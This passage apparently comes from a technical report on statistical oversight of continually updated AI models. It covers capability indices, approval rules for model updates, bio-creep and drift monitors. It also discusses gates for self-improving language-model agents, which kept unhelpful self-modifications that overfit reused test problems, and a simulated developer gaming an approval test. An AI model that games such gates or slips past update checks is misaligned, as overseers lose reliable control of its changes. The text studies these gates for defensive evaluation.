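Most requirements for a model have only one limit, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum response time. Cp then has no meaning, and Cpk uses the distance to that limit, as Jiang and Yang (2026) explain in *Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows*.

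A third index, Ppk, has the same formula as Cpk but a different σ. Cpk uses the short-term standard deviation, estimated from small groups of items made close together, while Ppk uses the standard deviation of all the measurements, which also includes any shifts between groups. Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, calculate both for 100 shaft diameters in 25 groups of four. The short-term standard deviation is 4.74 microns and the overall one is 6.11, so Cpk is 1.71 and Ppk is 1.32. The car industry's standard at the time used cut-offs of 1.33 and 1.67, so the shafts passed the higher cut-off on Cpk but missed the lower one on Ppk.

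For a continually learning system, the short-term spread is the variation among one version's answers, and the long-term spread also includes the differences between versions. Suppose a model's answers score 4 points above the minimum on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within any version. Cpk, which uses the short-term spread, is 4/3 = 1.33. If the versions' averages also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.75, the overall standard deviation is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and Ppk, which uses the long-term spread, is 1.07. If scores are normally distributed, expected failures rise from 32 per million answers to about 690.

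Steiner and colleagues always prefer Ppk, because customers experience all the variation, whatever its source. Jiang and Yang consider Cpk more useful for predicting how a stable process will perform, and treat Ppk as a snapshot of a process that may not be stable. For a model that changes every day, Steiner and colleagues' argument is stronger, since users will encounter many versions.

### Why stability comes first

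Statisticians generally accept that capability indices are usable only after control charts or similar evidence have shown a process to be in control, as Saha and Maiti (2015) note in *Trends and Practices in Process Capability Studies*. People calculate an index to predict future output, and last month's average and spread predict next month's output well only if the process stays similar. If a model's failure rate climbs steadily from 1 to 5 per cent over a month, the monthly average of 3 per cent understates the failure rate of the version now in use.

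An unstable process can also look capable if the samples come from the wrong moments. Steiner and colleagues describe a cutting tool that wears down, so its parts drift towards a specification limit until someone replaces the tool. A factory that measures five parts after each replacement will get a steady control chart and a high index, even though the last parts before each replacement are out of specification. A team that audits a model only on the day after retraining could make the same mistake if users' needs keep changing between retrainings.

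### From an index to a failure rate

With one specification limit and normally distributed measurements, the failure rate is Φ(−3 × index), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| One-sided index | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% |
| 0.68 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 0.135% |
| 1.33 | 32 per million |
| 1.67 | 0.3 per million |

A centred process with limits on both sides has twice the failure rate of a process with one limit and the same index, so NIST gives 64 failures per million for an index of 1.33. The customer-service model, with a 2 per cent failure rate in its weekly audits, has an index of 0.68, about half the common manufacturing minimum.

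To show by counting that a model fails no more than 32 times per million cases, with 95 per cent confidence, a team would need about 95,000 test cases without a failure. A factory measures how far each item is from the limit, so it can make a similar claim from a few hundred measurements, but only by assuming that the normal curve continues beyond the data.

### Scores that do not fit the formula

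A pass/fail score doesn't show how far a result is from the limit, but a capability index can be calculated from the failure rate instead. Saha and Maiti describe an index that Borges and Ho proposed in 2001, C = ⅓Φ⁻¹(1 − π/2), where π is the share of items that fail. It works for any kind of data, but it treats failures as if they were split equally between two sides, so a failure rate of 2 per cent gives 0.78 instead of the one-sided value of 0.68. Both versions only convert the failure rate to another scale and add no information to it.

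Another solution is to treat each week's failure rate as one measurement. In the 400-case audit, the weekly rate averages 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With a limit of 5 per cent, the index is (5 − 2)/(3 × 0.7) = 1.43. If the company audits 1,600 cases a week instead, the standard deviation halves and the index doubles to 2.86, even though customers get the same answers.

Cpk can also be misleading when measurements are skewed. Response times often have a long tail of slow answers. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 seconds, their standard deviation is also 2 seconds, and with a limit of 10 seconds Cpk is 8/6 = 1.33. Under a normal distribution, that Cpk would correspond to 32 late answers per million, but under the exponential distribution the number is about 6,700.

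For such data, statisticians replace the average with the median and the three standard deviations with the distance from the median to the 99.865th percentile. That lowers the index in this example to 0.73, which gives a much better warning. But only one answer in 741 lies beyond that percentile, and a sample of 400 has a 58 per cent chance of containing none of them, so the team must fit a curve to the data and rely on its tail to estimate the percentile. Jiang and Yang warn that passing a statistical test does not prove that the data follow the chosen curve. It is simpler to count the answers that exceed the 10-second limit.

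A model usually has to meet several requirements, and the lowest index can understate its overall failure rate. If a model fails each of three requirements 2 per cent of the time, every index is 0.68, but the share of answers that fail at least one requirement may be anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap. Saha and Maiti find that methods for several measurements at once are much less developed than those for a single measurement, and that their statistical properties are hard to obtain. For a model, the team can avoid most of this difficulty by counting an answer as a failure if it breaks any requirement.

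That count still gives a clumsy sentence and a leaked address equal weight. Leaks can have almost no effect on an average score. Suppose answers score 9 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 and a minimum acceptable score of 5, so the index is 1.33. If one answer in 10,000 now reveals another customer's address and scores zero, the index is still 1.33 to two decimal places. At 100,000 questions a week, the system would reveal ten customers' addresses a week. A weekly audit of 400 answers would find a leak in only about one week in 25. Such failures need a separate limit and a separate, larger test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that leaks occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 test cases with no leaks.

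### An index tried on two industrial systems

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, adapted Cpk for AI systems and applied it to two that companies already use. Their method starts with a specification limit agreed with the people responsible for the product. The team then draws a test sample that represents the important subgroups in the right proportions. Next comes bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, with replacement, to see how much the average varies. The middle 95 per cent of these averages form the confidence interval. For a minimum requirement, the index is

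(mean − LSL) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

An index below 1 is unacceptable, 1 is the minimum and anything above 2 is excellent.

One system uses camera images to estimate the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms. An estimate counts as correct if it falls within a range an expert worked out by hand, and the company required at least 70 per cent of estimates to be correct. The system got 35 of 42 images right, or 83 per cent. The bootstrap average was 83.4 per cent and the interval ran from 71.4 to 92.9 per cent, so the index is 13.4/12.0, or 1.12. The worked case shows the fraction upside down, which would give 0.89, but the reported result follows the definition. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the system if it kept monitoring it.

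The other system detects credit card fraud, and its company required it to catch at least 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1 per cent. The reported interval is 98.55 to 99.67 per cent, which gives an index of 1.98.

The formula looks like the one for Cpk, but Cpk divides by the spread of the outputs, and more data only make the estimate of that spread more precise. The new index divides by the uncertainty of the average, which shrinks as the sample grows. With four times as many deck images and the same accuracy, 140 correct out of 168, the index would be about 2.4, and the system would move from just above the minimum to excellent without any change in the model. A system that was right 71 per cent of the time would reach an index of 2 with about 32,000 images.

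The index exceeds 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so it is a familiar statistical test on a new scale. With 42 images, the result depends on how the team calculates the interval. Two standard methods for proportions, the Wilson and exact binomial intervals, give lower ends of 69.4 and 68.6 per cent, both below the limit, so the index would be less than 1. With the bootstrap method, one more wrong image would lower the index to about 0.92.

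The interval also accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. The seven errors occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck. If the foggy season brings more such images, accuracy could fall below the interval even though the model has not changed.

The reported fraud interval is too wide for the number of cases. With 9,033 frauds and 99.1 per cent recall, the 95 per cent interval should be about ±0.20 percentage points, but the reported one is ±0.56, which would fit about 1,100 cases. Resampling the whole test sample, as the method requires, would give an index of about 5.6 rather than the reported 1.98. A smaller sample of frauds would explain the difference, but Albertini and colleagues do not mention one. The system meets its limit either way, but the reported index should not serve as a benchmark for other systems.

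The system also flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, so more than half of its fraud alerts were wrong. An index based on recall does not reflect these false alerts or the size of the missed frauds, so a missed £10 fraud counts as much as a missed £10,000 one.

The index is useful because it measures how strong the evidence is. From a value of 1.12, a manager can see that 42 images are barely enough to show that a model with 83 per cent accuracy is comfortably above a requirement of 70 per cent. Using the index also stops a team from releasing a model because of a lucky result on a small test. The index reasonably rises with more data, because the evidence is stronger. But Albertini and colleagues interpret a high value as confidence that the system will "consistently meet" its specification, while the index measures consistency only in the average. A higher value may reflect a better model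 or just a larger test, so managers can compare two values only if they know both sample sizes.

The researchers presented the method and both results to four practitioners, two from the companies that supplied the cases and two from elsewhere. All four strongly agreed that bootstrapping was suitable and that they would use or recommend the approach. Three strongly agreed that the index was suitable for decisions on deployment. The fourth, a research engineer, only partly agreed and asked what another metric would add when the result is far from the limit and the decision is already obvious. Another practitioner warned that the index is valid only if a single metric captures everything that matters to the business.

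These interviews show that some practitioners find the method appealing. However, only four people were interviewed, and the researchers acknowledge that people may tend to agree with a method when its inventors present it. Nobody followed the two systems to see whether the index predicted how well they later worked.

### How uncertain an estimated Cpk is

An ordinary Cpk doesn't grow with the sample, but it is also an estimate. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, give its approximate standard error for n normally distributed measurements:

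SE = √[(1/9 + Cpk²/2) / n]

The 1/9 comes from uncertainty about the average, and the other term from uncertainty about the spread. With 32 measurements, a common size for an engineering check, and a true index of 1.33, the standard error is about 0.18. An estimate of 1.5 could therefore easily come from a process whose true index is below 1.33.

A process whose true index is exactly at the 1.33 threshold will pass about half the time, however large the sample. More data only narrow the range of true indices for which the decision is close to chance. With 32 measurements, a process whose true index is within 0.05 of the threshold gets the wrong decision more than 30 per cent of the time.

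To see how often this matters in practice, Jiang and Yang examined 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. They resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times and recorded how often the decision changed. The decision almost never changed for at least half of the dimensions, but for 7.8 per cent, the less common decision came up in more than a fifth of the resamples. The lesson for AI developers is that a fixed threshold works well for models that are clearly good or bad, but poorly for models near the threshold.

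One remedy is to require a safety margin. In *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), Jiang and Yang approve a process only if its estimated index is at least the threshold plus k standard errors. The constant k depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad process than to reject a good one. If it is 19 times as bad, the acceptable chance that the true index is below the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent, and k is 1.645. With 32 measurements and a threshold of 1.33, the process then needs an estimated index of about 1.62 to be approved.

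Applying this rule to the 880 dimensions with a cost ratio of 20 reduced the number of approvals from 396 to 331. The reported fall in expected losses is also large, but it follows from the method of calculation, because the rule minimises the same estimated loss that is used to judge it. The independent evidence comes from the simulations.

The simulations also show that a safety margin for small samples cannot make up for measuring the wrong quantity. In one simulation with skewed data and a cost ratio of 10, the plain threshold approved the process 99 per cent of the time, and the best of the corrected rules still approved it 91 per cent of the time. The reported losses imply that nearly every approval was a mistake.

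In *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), Jiang and Yang add a machine-learning correction for skewness and measurement error. They warn that the resulting probability concerns the approval decision, not the chance that an item will be defective. Similarly, a 5 per cent chance that an AI model's index is below its threshold does not mean that 5 per cent of its answers will be wrong.

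### What an index adds, and what an update does to it

For pass/fail results, an index adds very little. If an audit finds 8 failures in 400 cases, the company can report a failure rate of 2 per cent, an upper bound of about 3.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and a limit of 5 per cent. The formula of Albertini and colleagues would reduce these to a single number, about 2, and a reader couldn't recover the failure rate or the size of the test from it.

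An index is more useful when the team can measure how narrowly each case passed. Suppose a model must answer within 10 seconds and its response times are close to normally distributed. Before an update they average 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, and afterwards 7 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.9. A test of 400 requests will probably find no late answers from either version. But the index falls from 1.67 to 1.11, which shows the team that there is much less room for the next change.

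Strictly, each update creates a new process with its own average and spread, so the team has to estimate the index again. NIST recommends at least 100 measurements for a capability study, and its formula for approximate confidence limits requires at least 25. If a model changes as often as Composer, the weekly audit yields only about 12 cases per version. Even if the formula held for 12 cases, the standard error at an index of 1.33 would be 0.3, which is too large to distinguish a good version from a poor one.

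The team can pool the versions and calculate Ppk, but the result is a guide to next month only if the updating procedure keeps producing versions of similar quality. For worn tools, Steiner and colleagues suggest checking this by calculating the index for each period and seeing whether the values are stable or improving. The car industry's standard also allowed for processes that were "chronically unstable" but predictable, and set a minimum Ppk of 1.67 for them. Such processes are the closest that capability analysis comes to a learning system. The comparison still makes the model seem more predictable than it is, because each retrained model has a different starting point, whereas a new tool starts in the same condition as the last one did.

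Comparing two versions of a model case by case can overstate how much an update changed. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) labels each question by whether a model can answer it, based on five attempts, and counts how many labels change after training. Some labels change even when the researchers test the same model twice. If a model has an even chance of getting either label on a question, two tests will disagree half the time. A team should therefore also test the old version twice, and subtract the disagreement between those two tests from the disagreement between the old and new versions.

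## Simulations of approving many updates in sequence

Testing every update before release does not by itself stop a system from getting worse. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad updates, a company that tests one bad update a day will approve about 18 of them in a year. Small losses that the tests allow also add up, even when every test result is correct. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from simulations, because researchers know the true quality of each version only in a simulation.

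### A stream of proposed updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) responded to an FDA discussion paper that preceded predetermined change control plans. In its model, the developer proposes a new version at each time step, which may be better or worse than the last. The developer may use every earlier result to design it. New labelled cases also arrive at each step. An approval rule uses them to compare the proposed version with earlier ones, and either releases it or waits for more cases until a time limit runs out.

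A version is acceptable if it is better than the reference version on at least one measure and not worse by more than a set amount, called a non-inferiority margin, on any other. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may be slightly less effective than the standard one if it has other advantages. For a diagnostic model, the measures might be sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Without a margin, an update that raised sensitivity by ten points and lowered specificity by a tenth of a point would fail.

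The rule also needs a reference version to compare each update with, such as the original model or the current one. Draft Annex 22 does not specify which to use.

### Bio-creep in numbers

Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and the margin is 0.01. The first update raises sensitivity by 0.0001 and lowers specificity by 0.01. The second does the reverse, and the developer keeps alternating. Every update is acceptable under the rule that compares it with the current version. After twenty approvals, each measure has gained 0.0001 ten times and lost 0.01 ten times, so both are at about 0.80. This decline, called bio-creep, occurs here even if every test result is correct.

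The rule that compares updates with the original would stop this at the second update, because both measures would then be below 0.90. But it doesn't protect later improvements. If the developer had raised both measures to 0.95, the rule would still accept a version with a sensitivity of 0.901 and a specificity of 0.89.

Feng and colleagues therefore call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Their first error rate, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time steps. Their second, the bad approval and benchmark ratios, is more lenient towards developers who make real progress. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on every measure. One ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of benchmarks in the window, and the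 other divides the number of wrongly named benchmarks by the same total. If the ratios divided by the number of approvals instead, a developer could easily lower them by alternating between two nearly identical versions to gain more approvals.

Three statistical methods keep these rates below a limit:

- Gate-keeping compares a proposed version with the approved ones from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. To be approved wrongly, a version must pass the first comparison that it should have failed, so the later comparisons add no further risk.
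- A group-sequential test examines the same version several times as cases arrive, and divides the permitted chance of error among those looks.
- Alpha-investing treats the permitted error as money. Each test spends some, and the money returns when the test leaves the window. With a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps, a developer who spends evenly can test each update at an error rate of about 0.013. Under the ratios, one new benchmark doubles the budget.

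If the window never ended, the used allowance for errors would never be restored, and the rule would eventually approve almost nothing. But with a window of 15 steps, the limit of 0.2 applies to each window rather than to the whole life of the system, so over 100 steps it would permit more than one bad approval on average.

### What each rule approved

Feng and colleagues compared six rules, using a margin of five percentage points and running each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, every proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between declining and improving every ten steps. In a third, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of data, which usually helped. The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity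 were similar, except that the model in the third simulation had a higher original specificity.

| Approval rule | Steady decline: final value | Decline and improvement: final value | Retraining on more data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
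| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the bad approval and benchmark ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Each of the two simple rules failed in a different simulation. When quality declined steadily, the rule that compares updates with the current version approved an average of 9.9 versions, counting the first, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points. When quality rose and fell, the rule that compares updates with the original version approved 43 versions, with up to 6.3 bad approvals in a single window. The two rules with error limits made no bad approvals in either simulation, although 50 runs are too few to show that such approvals are very rare.

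The authors conclude that error control did not substantially reduce the approval of good updates, which is right for the final models. In the retraining simulation, every rule that allowed updates finished with a sensitivity of 95 or 96 per cent, because a cautious rule that misses several small improvements will eventually approve one large enough to detect. But the rules with error limits delayed improvement. Over the whole run, their sensitivity averaged almost ten points less than that of approving everything, and patients would have had the worse model in the meantime. Most of that loss came from testing on limited data at all, since the simple rules lost nearly as much.

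When each proposal was four points better than the current version, the delay also lowered average sensitivity. It was about 75.5 per cent under the error limits, 77.1 per cent under comparison with the current version and 79.0 per cent when everything was approved. The article's text reports a 4 per cent gap between the final models, but its results show them all at about 80 per cent.

### When the population changes

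These guarantees assume that the patient population, and the relation between patients' data and their illnesses, stay the same. The method still works if all versions get better or worse together, because their ranking does not change. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, versions that looked better on one month's cases were worse on the next month's, and limiting the bad approval count produced an average sensitivity of 68.7 per cent, against 71.2 per cent for never updating.

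*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the limit on bad approvals with a limit on average loss, a score that rises as predictions get worse. The software may also abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. The method guarantees that the expected average loss over the whole period will not exceed the loss for abstaining plus a margin, whatever the developer proposes. This guarantee holds only if the population changes by a limited amount from step to step and representative labelled cases arrive at every step.

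The adaptive method runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving nearly everything, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. Feng tried it in four simulations with 50 steps and 75 labelled cases per step. Conventional testing did well in the two simulations with a stable population, but badly in a third because the population shifted whenever a conventional test approved a new version. The adaptive method, choosing among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best of the four fixed strategies in all four simulations, and it abstained more often when shifts were severe.

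The benefit was smaller on real data. In a test of predicting deaths in intensive care from ten years of hospital records, an unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly retraining gave an average loss of 0.075, and the adaptive method gave about 0.08. In a second test, which predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the adaptive method did almost as well as repeated testing, the best strategy there.

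The guarantee limits only the average loss, and it is weaker than it may seem. In the simulations, the loss assigned to abstaining was equal to the first model's loss and the margin was 60 per cent of that, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 1.6 times the first model's. Many good weeks could also hide a few very bad ones.

### Reusing one test set

In all these simulations, fresh labelled cases arrive at every step, but many teams have only one good test set. A developer who reuses it for every update can gradually fit the model to it, even if the only feedback is whether each update passed.

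*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who deliberately used a test's approvals to guide later updates. The starting model was already the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer changed one irrelevant part of the model at a time and kept going in the same direction whenever the test approved. The test had 100 cases, and the developer received only a yes or a no for each of 50 updates. With a 10 per cent error rate for each update and no correction for repeated testing, the test approved at least one harmful update in 75 per cent of runs. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

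The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among all the versions that the developer might propose. The developer may propose a different version after an approval than after a rejection, so 15 tests involve 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 possible versions. If the total permitted error is 10 per cent, each test is allowed about 0.0003 per cent, and few good updates can pass.

Feng and colleagues make the correction less strict in three ways. They pass the error allowance of an approved update on to later tests. They account for the tendency of similar models to succeed and fail on the same cases. They also let the developer declare a series of hypothetical updates in advance, and the correction is smaller the more closely the real updates follow that plan. With 800 test cases and 15 mostly good updates, the Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, and the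 new methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The best new method reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Bonferroni. In the simulation with the harmful updates, all the corrected methods kept the chance of any bad approval to 10 per cent.

### Gates for language model agents

The same problem has reappeared in agents that improve themselves. Such an agent proposes a change to its own instructions, tries it on a small set of problems, and usually keeps it if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this method on small language models, reusing 40 problems to decide which changes to keep and using 120 others to check those decisions. When no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and between 72 and 100 per cent of these did not help. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

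The proposed replacement uses the same betting idea as an e-detector. The stake starts at 1. It rises by half when only the new version gets a problem right, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20. This limits the chance of adopting a useless change to 5 per cent, provided that the change was not fitted to the test problems. Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins without a loss, so if each of the 40 problems counts once, a change must raise the score by at least 20 percentage points. The 5 per cent limit applies to each proposal separately, so 100 useless proposals could still lead to five false adoptions.

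Other researchers limit errors over the whole run. *SGM* (2025) aims to bound the chance of accepting even one change that brings no improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive change a smaller share of a total error budget, so the total error stays bounded however many changes the agent proposes. Gao, Qi and Cui argue in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) that such strict limits block too many good changes. They instead control the expected share of bad changes among those accepted.

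They tested their method on three sets of tasks with two language models, over 30 rounds of proposals. When they kept every change that scored higher, an average of 45.6 per cent of the accepted updates were not improvements. Their gate cut this to 2.8 per cent. Of two versions of the stricter gate from *SGM*, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs.

The two methods differed less in their final scores than in those error rates. On average, agents gained 24.8 percentage points with the new gate and about 23.6 when they kept whichever version scored higher. The new gate accepted only 11 to 21 per cent of the real improvements, compared with 38 to 60 per cent for the other method, but it avoided the other method's losses along the way. Its formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. At the settings used, the guarantee allows up to 30 per cent of accepted updates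 to score at least ten points below the current version, and it places no limit on smaller losses. It therefore does not rule out bio-creep, although very little occurred in these experiments.

It is unclear whether strict control must have such large drawbacks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports a method that ensures, with a chosen probability, that every accepted change is a real improvement. In its experiments, the share of false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7 per cent to zero, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The answer probably depends on how large the real improvements are and how many test cases are available.

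The result also depends on what the test assumes until the data show otherwise, as it does with a cap on total change. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare a gate that releases an update unless a test detects harm with one that releases it only if a test shows that any loss is within the margin. They simulated an update whose loss slightly exceeded the margin for one of 32 groups of users, with 512 test cases per group. The first gate released it in 99.7 per cent of trials and the second in 2.6 per cent. With less data or more groups, harm becomes harder to detect, so the first gate becomes easier to pass. Cursor releases a new Composer version when no test result is significantly worse, which sounds like the first kind of gate if "significantly" has its statistical meaning.

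The second kind of gate needs far more data. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a small network that reads handwritten digits. They had about 36 test cases for each digit and a margin of three percentage points, and no update passed, even in a trial where retraining slightly improved average accuracy. Under their cautious formula, the uncertainty with 36 cases is about 41 percentage points. Reducing it to three would take about 6,700 cases per digit.

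### Fresh test cases for every update

A team can avoid reusing its test cases if it can generate new ones. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, did this for agents that analyse data and decide whether the data support a claim. Before each release, they froze the new version and ran it on newly simulated data for which the claim was false. They released it only if they could show that its rate of false claims was low enough. They limited the chance of wrongly approving update r to an amount proportional to 1/r². These amounts have a finite sum, so the chance of ever releasing a bad version stays below 0.5 per cent over any number of updates. The amount of simulated data needed for update r grows only with the logarithm of r.

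In one example, an agent judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body as a reference product does, and a language model proposed an update to the agent in each of ten rounds. When the updates were tested on a stored set of cases, versions with a false-claim rate above the 5 per cent target passed in four of 20 runs. With fresh cases, no such version passed in any run, and the final agents kept 82 per cent of the statistical power that an ideal selection of updates would have achieved. In a second example, about product experiments, no such version passed even with stored cases, because those cases happened to cover the situations in which the bad updates went wrong.

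Comparing every version with one fixed reference also prevents bio-creep in the false-claim rate. But the guarantee covers only the situations the team simulates, and nobody can simulate most customer questions and know the right answers, as statisticians can with a drug trial. An agent's memory must also stay frozen between releases, so the agent can't learn continuously from each case.

### Updates that arrive faster than labels

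For the customer-service model with a 2 per cent failure rate, suppose the company wants to show that an update fails at most one percentage point more often than the version it replaces. It gives both versions the same questions, and each version fails on 1 per cent of the questions where the other succeeds. To have an 80 per cent chance of approving an equally good update, with a 5 per cent chance of approving one that is a full point worse, the company needs about 1,240 questions:

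(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,240

At 400 graded answers a week, that takes three weeks, even if the old version's answers need no grading. Composer could go through about 100 versions in that time.

Daily testing adds more to the number of graded answers needed than stricter error control does. If the company updates daily and wants at most a 10 per cent chance of any bad approval in a year, each test needs an error rate of 0.027 per cent and about 3,700 questions, three times as many as without the stricter control. Running that test every day takes about 1.35 million graded answers a year, and the weekly audit provides about 21,000.

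The company could instead combine several weeks of learning into one update and test that. The retraining simulation supports this, since the slower rules eventually caught up. Combining updates would suit a model that learns from stored records better than one like Cursor's Tab, which learns from reactions to its latest version. With a stored test set, the company wouldn't have to wait for labels, but a system that updates every five hours would use up 15 tests in about three days, and the corrections for reuse become more severe with every test.

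Late labels cause a further problem. Suppose the hospital model that predicts 30-day survival retrains every night. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, a proposed version waited three to ten steps for enough evidence. With nightly steps, that limit would expire before the first outcome was known, so the rule would approve nothing. If the hospital instead releases each version without waiting, it will have built about 30 more versions on top of a bad one before it can detect the fault from the outcomes. Going back to the last good version would then mean discarding a month of learning.

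## Experiments on detecting drift in inputs, outputs and graders

When researchers introduce a change into a data stream at a known moment, they can count how many cases pass before a monitor raises an alarm, and how often it raises one when nothing has changed. A company watching a live system can rarely measure either, because it doesn't know whether or when the system changed.

### Monitors that learn what to look for

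A monitor for text or images has to reduce each case to a number. Zhou and colleagues explain that a narrow measure reacts quickly to the change the team expected but may miss others, while a broad one covers more changes but reacts slowly. Their monitor revises its measure as it runs, and still limits false alarms because it is an e-detector.

Before each new case arrives, the monitor prepares its bet in three steps:

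1. It turns every past case into a list of features. These are either the numbers from an embedding model or a language model's answers to yes/no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.
2. It finds the point in the past where the features before and after differ most, and treats this as the provisional start of a change.
3. It trains a simple classifier to tell the cases before that point from the cases after it.

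The classifier then gives the new case a score between 0 and 1. The monitor subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a fixed set of cases from before any change, to get a difference r. It then multiplies the gambler's stakes by 1 + 0.5r, so a new case that scores 0.9 against a calibration average of 0.5 raises them by 20 per cent. If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only noise, so on average new cases score about the same as calibration cases and the bets make no money. This holds only if the monitor fixes its classifier before it sees the new case and never trains it on the calibration set.

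Zhou and colleagues simulated 2,000 unchanging streams at each of four calibration set sizes, from 10 to 1,000 cases, to find out how large the set must be. The average time to a false alarm was longer than the target in nearly every setting, but it fell short with 10 calibration cases and a target of 10,000 observations. The researchers therefore used 30 cases in their other experiments. The simulated data were simple, with at most five numbers per case, but the researchers also found no sign of excess false alarms in 100 unchanging streams of reviews and of bird photographs. They did not run that check on the language-model version, but argue from its construction that the result carries over.

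The experiments used two collections with known changes planted in them. In the restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52 to 88 per cent. In the photographs, either the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17 to 64 per cent or the share with white crowns rose from 30 to 95 per cent. A monitor set in advance to bet on mentions of the atmosphere would multiply its stake by 1.24 for each review with a mention and by 0.74 for each review without one. After the change, a stake of one unit would typically grow to 300 in about 37 reviews. The equivalent figures are about 30 photographs for yellow bills and 21 for white crowns. A monitor that has to learn what to bet on needs some additional cases.

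At the same target for false alarms, the language-model version was fastest on the reviews and only slightly slower than a reference monitor that knew the exact difference between old and new reviews. An average of the language-model and embedding versions came second on the reviews and first on both sets of birds. A fixed monitor that compared each review with a written description of the change was surprisingly slow, which suggests a team can guess the right change and still measure it badly. When a monitor never signalled, the researchers counted the rest of the stream as its delay, so the average delays do not show how many changes each monitor missed.

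The third data set came from a deployed AI scribe that drafts appointment notes for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco. Its vendor updated the model on 25 February 2026 without disclosing what had changed. The monitors analyzed doctors' corrections to 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the learning monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. This time the embedding version beat the language-model version, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes.

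The language-model version was more useful for explaining the change. Its questions about removing unneeded content applied to 79 per cent of notes before the update and 60 per cent afterwards, and many doctors reported better structure and less clutter. But the share of notes to which its questions about clinical corrections applied rose from 56 to 61 per cent. The monitors had correctly detected a change that was mostly an improvement, though somebody should have investigated the rise in clinical corrections.

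### Unusual images among ordinary ones

A fixed measure can work well if the team knows what normal inputs look like. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), mostly FDA researchers, tested one on medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They trained neural networks to turn each image into a list of features, then measured how similar that list was to the average for the training images. They plotted the similarity scores of single images on a three-sigma chart, and daily average scores on both a three-sigma chart and a CUSUM chart.

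Each simulation covered 60 days with 100 images a day. In one simulation, at most 1 per cent of the CT scans were views from the wrong angle in the first month, and 3 to 5 per cent in the second. The three-sigma chart of daily averages signalled on day 34, but most later averages were within its limits, because a few odd images barely change the average of 100 images. The CUSUM signalled two days after the change. When the unusual images were not chest X-rays at all, it signalled on the first day.

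Children's X-rays among adult ones were harder to recognise. The chart for single images caught 85.4 per cent of them and correctly passed 85.1 per cent of the adult images. On a day with four children's X-rays among 100, it would flag about three of them along with 14 adult images. The CUSUM of daily averages detected the change quickly but had also given false alarms before it.

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of chart. The chart caught only 1.4 per cent of the wrongly angled CT scans when it used features from a network trained without labels, compared with 98.5 per cent when it used features from the best network. The best network had trained on labelled examples of the wrong angles, which a hospital will not have for a problem it does not expect. Zamzmi and colleagues also warn that an alarm doesn't identify its cause. The signal from the children's X-rays could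 equally have come from a new hospital site or a different way of taking the images.

### When the grader drifts

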